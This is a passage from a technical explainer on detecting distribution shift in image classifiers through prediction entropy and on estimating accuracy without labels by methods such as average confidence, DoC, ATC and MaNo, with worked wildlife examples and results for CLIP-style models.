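$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 1.44}{0.01} \approx 2{,}260$$

images. Halving the rise quadruples this number. For a rise of 0.47, the difference that Adachi and colleagues measured between ImageNet and ImageNet-A, about 100 images per set would be enough with the same standard deviation. A reference set of 50,000 images would cut the number of new images needed for a rise of 0.1 from 2,260 to about 1,160.

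The calculation assumes independent images. If a wildlife camera takes bursts of ten almost identical frames, 2,260 frames contain little more information than 226 separate pictures, so it is better to average each burst first. Repeated testing also produces false alarms. A test run every hour at the 5% level will give more than one a day on average.

A two-sample test can also compare the whole distributions of entropy in two sets of images. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, compares the share of images below each entropy value in the two sets and uses the largest difference. With n images in each set, a difference above about 1.36√(2/n) is significant at the 5% level.

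Statistical significance is a poor measure of how much the shift matters. With 50,000 images per set, the test of means will usually detect a rise of only 0.02 nats, which may come with no meaningful drop in accuracy.

### Why detecting a shift does not reveal the accuracy

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift without labels from the target data. Even someone who knew the full distributions of labelled source images and unlabelled target images would have to assume something about how the labels changed.

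A small example shows why. Suppose that foxes and badgers are equally common by day, and that 90% of foxes but only 40% of badgers look reddish in the pictures. A classifier that labels every reddish animal "fox" and every other animal "badger" is right 75% of the time. At night, the share of reddish pictures rises from 65% to 80%. There are at least two possible explanations:

- **Covariate shift.** A reddish picture is still as likely to show a fox as before. Accuracy falls to about 73%.
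- **Label shift.** Foxes now make up 80% of the animals, and each species looks as it did before. Accuracy rises to 84%.

The unlabelled pictures are the same in both cases, so no statistic computed from them can tell which accuracy is correct.

### Three estimates based on confidence

Average confidence (AC) is the simplest estimate of accuracy. It is the mean top probability over the N new images:

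$$\text{AC}_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_k p_{ik}$$

Average confidence (AC) equals accuracy if overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out on the new images, which is a weaker condition than perfect calibration. A classifier calibrated by day in the fox example would give an AC of 73% at night, which is right under covariate shift and 11 points too low under label shift. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) notes that AC relies on the covariate-shift assumption. Even under covariate shift, AC will be too high if the shift makes the model overconfident.

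Difference of confidences (DoC), from Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, starts from the accuracy on a labelled reference set and subtracts the fall in average confidence:

$$\text{DoC estimate} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{ref}} - (\text{AC}_{\text{ref}} - \text{AC}_{\text{new}})$$

The model may be miscalibrated, but the difference between its average confidence and its accuracy has to be the same on both sets.

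Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced, can use entropy directly. It sets a threshold t so that the share of reference images with entropy below t equals the reference accuracy. The estimate is then the share of new images below the same threshold:

$$\text{ATC estimate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[H_i < t]$$

ATC doesn't need calibrated probabilities. Its accuracy estimate is correct when the number of wrong predictions below the entropy threshold equals the number of correct predictions above it. If a style causes the model to give one wrong class a much higher probability than the rest, more wrong predictions fall below the threshold. ATC will then overestimate accuracy unless the number of correct predictions above the threshold rises by at least as much.

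Suppose a model has an accuracy of 70% and an average confidence of 75% on the reference set. On the new images, its average confidence is 66%, and 58% of the entropies are below the threshold. AC estimates the accuracy at 66%, DoC at 61% and ATC at 58%.

Guillory and colleagues tested AC and DoC on ordinary ImageNet classifiers. On natural shifts, such as sketches and renditions, AC's accuracy estimates were off by 9.2 percentage points on average and DoC's by 7.2. Assuming no change in accuracy gave an error of 23 points. They also fitted a regression on labeled, artificially corrupted images to predict the fall in accuracy from the fall in confidence. This reduced DoC's error to 5.0 points, while the same method with average entropy had an error of 7.5. On ImageNet-A, the DoC regression was still off by 38.9 points.

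Garg and colleagues compared all three estimates, also on ordinary classifiers. These are the average errors in percentage points for a DenseNet, a convolutional network, after temperature scaling on ordinary ImageNet photographs:

| Estimate | Natural shifts | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| AC | 6.02 | 8.51 |
| DoC | 5.76 | 7.90 |
| ATC with top probability | 2.17 | 2.53 |
| ATC with entropy | 0.80 | 4.89 |

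ATC was clearly the best here, but it did worse when the test set contained new varieties of familiar classes, such as unfamiliar breeds under the label "dog". On four datasets of this kind, the entropy version's accuracy estimates were off by 7 to 18 points.

### MaNo

Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *MANO*, argue that the softmax makes such estimates worse because it magnifies errors in the logits. Suppose two classes should both have a logit of 3, but an error raises one to 5. The softmax then gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Replacing $e^z$ with the first three terms of its series, 1 + z + z²/2, gives values of 18.5 and 8.5, or probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31.

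MaNo chooses between these two ways of normalising the logits for each set of images:

1. It computes $\Phi = -\frac{1}{NK}\sum_i\sum_k \log p_{ik}$ from the softmax probabilities. This equals log K plus the average KL(u‖p), so it is larger when the posteriors are further from uniform.
2. If Φ is above 5, MaNo keeps the softmax. Otherwise it uses the three-term series.
3. It combines the resulting probabilities $q_{ik}$ into one score, $\left(\frac{1}{NK}\sum_i\sum_k q_{ik}^4\right)^{1/4}$.

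The fourth power in the MaNo score gives most of the weight to high probabilities. Xie and colleagues prove that the score falls as the average Tsallis entropy (a generalisation of ordinary entropy) rises, so MaNo is closely related to average entropy. The score isn't a percentage, and converting it into an accuracy requires some labelled shifted datasets.

The rule treats nearly uniform posteriors as a sign that the logits are unreliable. This is an odd safeguard against overconfidence, because a confidently wrong model produces posteriors far from uniform, and MaNo then keeps the softmax. The rule's behavior also depends on the number of classes. Φ is never below log K, which exceeds the threshold of 5 for 149 or more classes, so the rule as printed always keeps the softmax for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

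MaNo still did well in its developers' tests on ordinary classifiers. They used R², where 1 is a perfect fit, to measure how closely a straight line fitted the relation between each score and accuracy. On PACS, which has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes, MaNo's average R² was 0.89, compared with 0.44 for average entropy. On ImageNet-C, the R² values were much closer, at 0.993 for MaNo and 0.969 for average entropy. These tests did not include CLIP-style models.

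### Evidence from CLIP-style models

AC can't differ from the true accuracy by more than the ECE. For zero-shot CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder, Liang and colleagues' ECE measurements put AC within 3 to 8 points of the true accuracy on the four ImageNet variants. With ResNet-50, AC probably overestimates accuracy on ImageNet-A by about 21 points. Temperature scaling should make AC more useful for poorly calibrated models, since the correction often transfers to shifted images.

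Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, tested the scores directly on two zero-shot CLIP models. They used 95 corrupted versions of ImageNet's validation set and 30 more with 3D effects, such as fog that thickens with distance. The table gives R² for the relation with accuracy:

| Score | ViT-B/32, ImageNet-C | ConvNeXt, ImageNet-C | ViT-B/32, 3D effects | ConvNeXt, 3D effects |
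|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | 0.931 | 0.957 | 0.898 | 0.853 |
| AC | 0.930 | 0.964 | 0.941 | 0.914 |
| DoC | 0.931 | 0.964 | 0.938 | 0.903 |
| ATC | 0.958 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 0.973 |
| MaNo | 0.861 | 0.900 | 0.962 | 0.932 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.989 | 0.964 | 0.976 | 0.970 |

Average entropy therefore tracks the accuracy of these models well when corruptions cause the shift. But a high R² doesn't mean the estimates are accurate. If AC were 20 points too high on every set, its R² could still be 1. The table also covers only artificial changes, and accuracy on sketches or paintings may not follow the same line.

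MaNo's weaker results on ImageNet-C may come from CLIP's large logits. On an ImageNet photograph, the top class typically has a logit of 31 and the others 17. At those values, the softmax makes the top class about 1.2 million times as probable as each of the others, while the three-term series makes it only about three times as probable. Deng and colleagues describe a version of MaNo that compares the KL divergence itself with 5, so it could use the softmax for mild corruptions and the series for severe ones, which would put the scores on very different scales.

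The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values of a matrix whose rows are the posteriors for each image. It is high when predictions are both confident and spread over many classes. If a classifier is certain about four images and assigns two to each of two classes, the nuclear norm is 2.83. If it assigns all four to the same class, the nuclear norm is 2. Average entropy is zero in both cases, so it misses collapse onto a few classes, as when CLIP labels 30% of rough drawings "squiggle" or "line".

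*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested ATC and DoC on linear classifiers trained on the image embeddings of an OpenCLIP model. ATC's error relative to the true accuracy was 3% on ImageNet-V2 and 16% on ImageNet-C, compared with 8% and 13% for DoC. On the four styles of Office-Home, ATC's error ranged from 28% to 84%. Another method, which measures how often several such classifiers agree, had errors of 10% to 14% on the same styles, but it was unreliable for comparing zero-shot models.

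Average entropy works less well for choosing between models. Deng and colleagues ranked ImageNet classifiers and 90 zero-shot vision-language models on six shifted sets. The average rank correlation with accuracy was 0.67 for entropy, 0.81 for AC, 0.94 for DoC and 0.94 for ATC. Models differ in how sharp their posteriors are, so the model with the lowest entropy is not necessarily the most accurate. DoC and ATC allow for this by using each model's accuracy on ordinary images.

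Even ATC ranks models poorly on some natural shifts. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 109 ordinary ImageNet classifiers and found a rank correlation of 0.99 on ImageNet-V2, 0.74 on ImageNet-R and 0.50 on ImageNet-A. On PACS, ATC worked better for models initialized with CLIP's weights than with weights from ordinary supervised training. Yu and colleagues suggest that CLIP's weights make overconfidence less likely, but these models had all been trained further on labelled images.

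### Three ways to misread the average

**A changed class mix** can raise average entropy even when the images in each class look the same as before. Suppose the average entropy is 0.5 for foxes, 0.4 for deer and 1.2 for badgers. With 30% foxes, 60% deer and 10% badgers, the average over all images is 0.51. If badgers rise to 50% and deer fall to 20%, with foxes still at 30%, the average rises to 0.83.

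To check for this, one can estimate the new class mix and compute the average entropy the reference images would produce with that mix. The method by Han and colleagues includes a way to estimate the mix without labels. It starts with a guess at the class shares, multiplies each posterior by them and rescales the result to sum to one. For example, if the current shares are 20% foxes and 80% badgers, a posterior of 0.6 for fox and 0.4 for badger becomes 0.27 and 0.73. The method then averages the adjusted posteriors, optionally blends the average with a prior guess, and repeats the process with the result as the new estimate.

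If the estimated class mix implies an average entropy of 0.83 but the actual average is 1.2, something besides the mix has probably changed. This procedure assumes that each class looks the same as before, so CLIP's bias toward certain classes can show up as a change in the mix. Labelling a random sample of the new images avoids that problem.

**Editing the class list or prompt** can have the same effect even when the images stay the same. Suppose a model gives an image probabilities of 0.90 for "fox" and 0.05 each for "deer" and "badger", for an entropy of 0.39. If someone adds "red fox" to the list and it gets the same logit as "fox", each of those two labels gets a probability of about 0.47, and the entropy rises to 0.90.

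To check for software changes, the user can store a few hundred images and score them again with every batch. If their entropies change, the cause is in the software, since the images are the same. It also helps to record the model version, prompts, class list, temperature and image-resizing settings with each result. After deliberately changing any of these, the user has to recompute the reference entropies and ATC's threshold.

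**Opposite changes in entropy can cancel out in the mean.** Infrared might make deer in an open field stand out more but blur badgers in the undergrowth. The share of pictures with an entropy below 0.2 could then rise from 20% to 40%, while enough other predictions became flatter to keep the mean the same. A test of means would miss this, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would find a difference of at least 0.20. With 200 pictures in each set, any difference above 0.136 is significant. Comparing the average entropy of each predicted class can then help locate the change.

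A shift can also replace confident correct predictions with equally confident wrong ones, leaving the whole distribution of entropy unchanged. Counting the predicted classes may reveal this if the errors favor a few labels. Otherwise, the surest check is to label some of the new images. If accuracy is about 70%, labeling 200 random images gives an estimate of it with a margin of error of roughly 6 percentage points.
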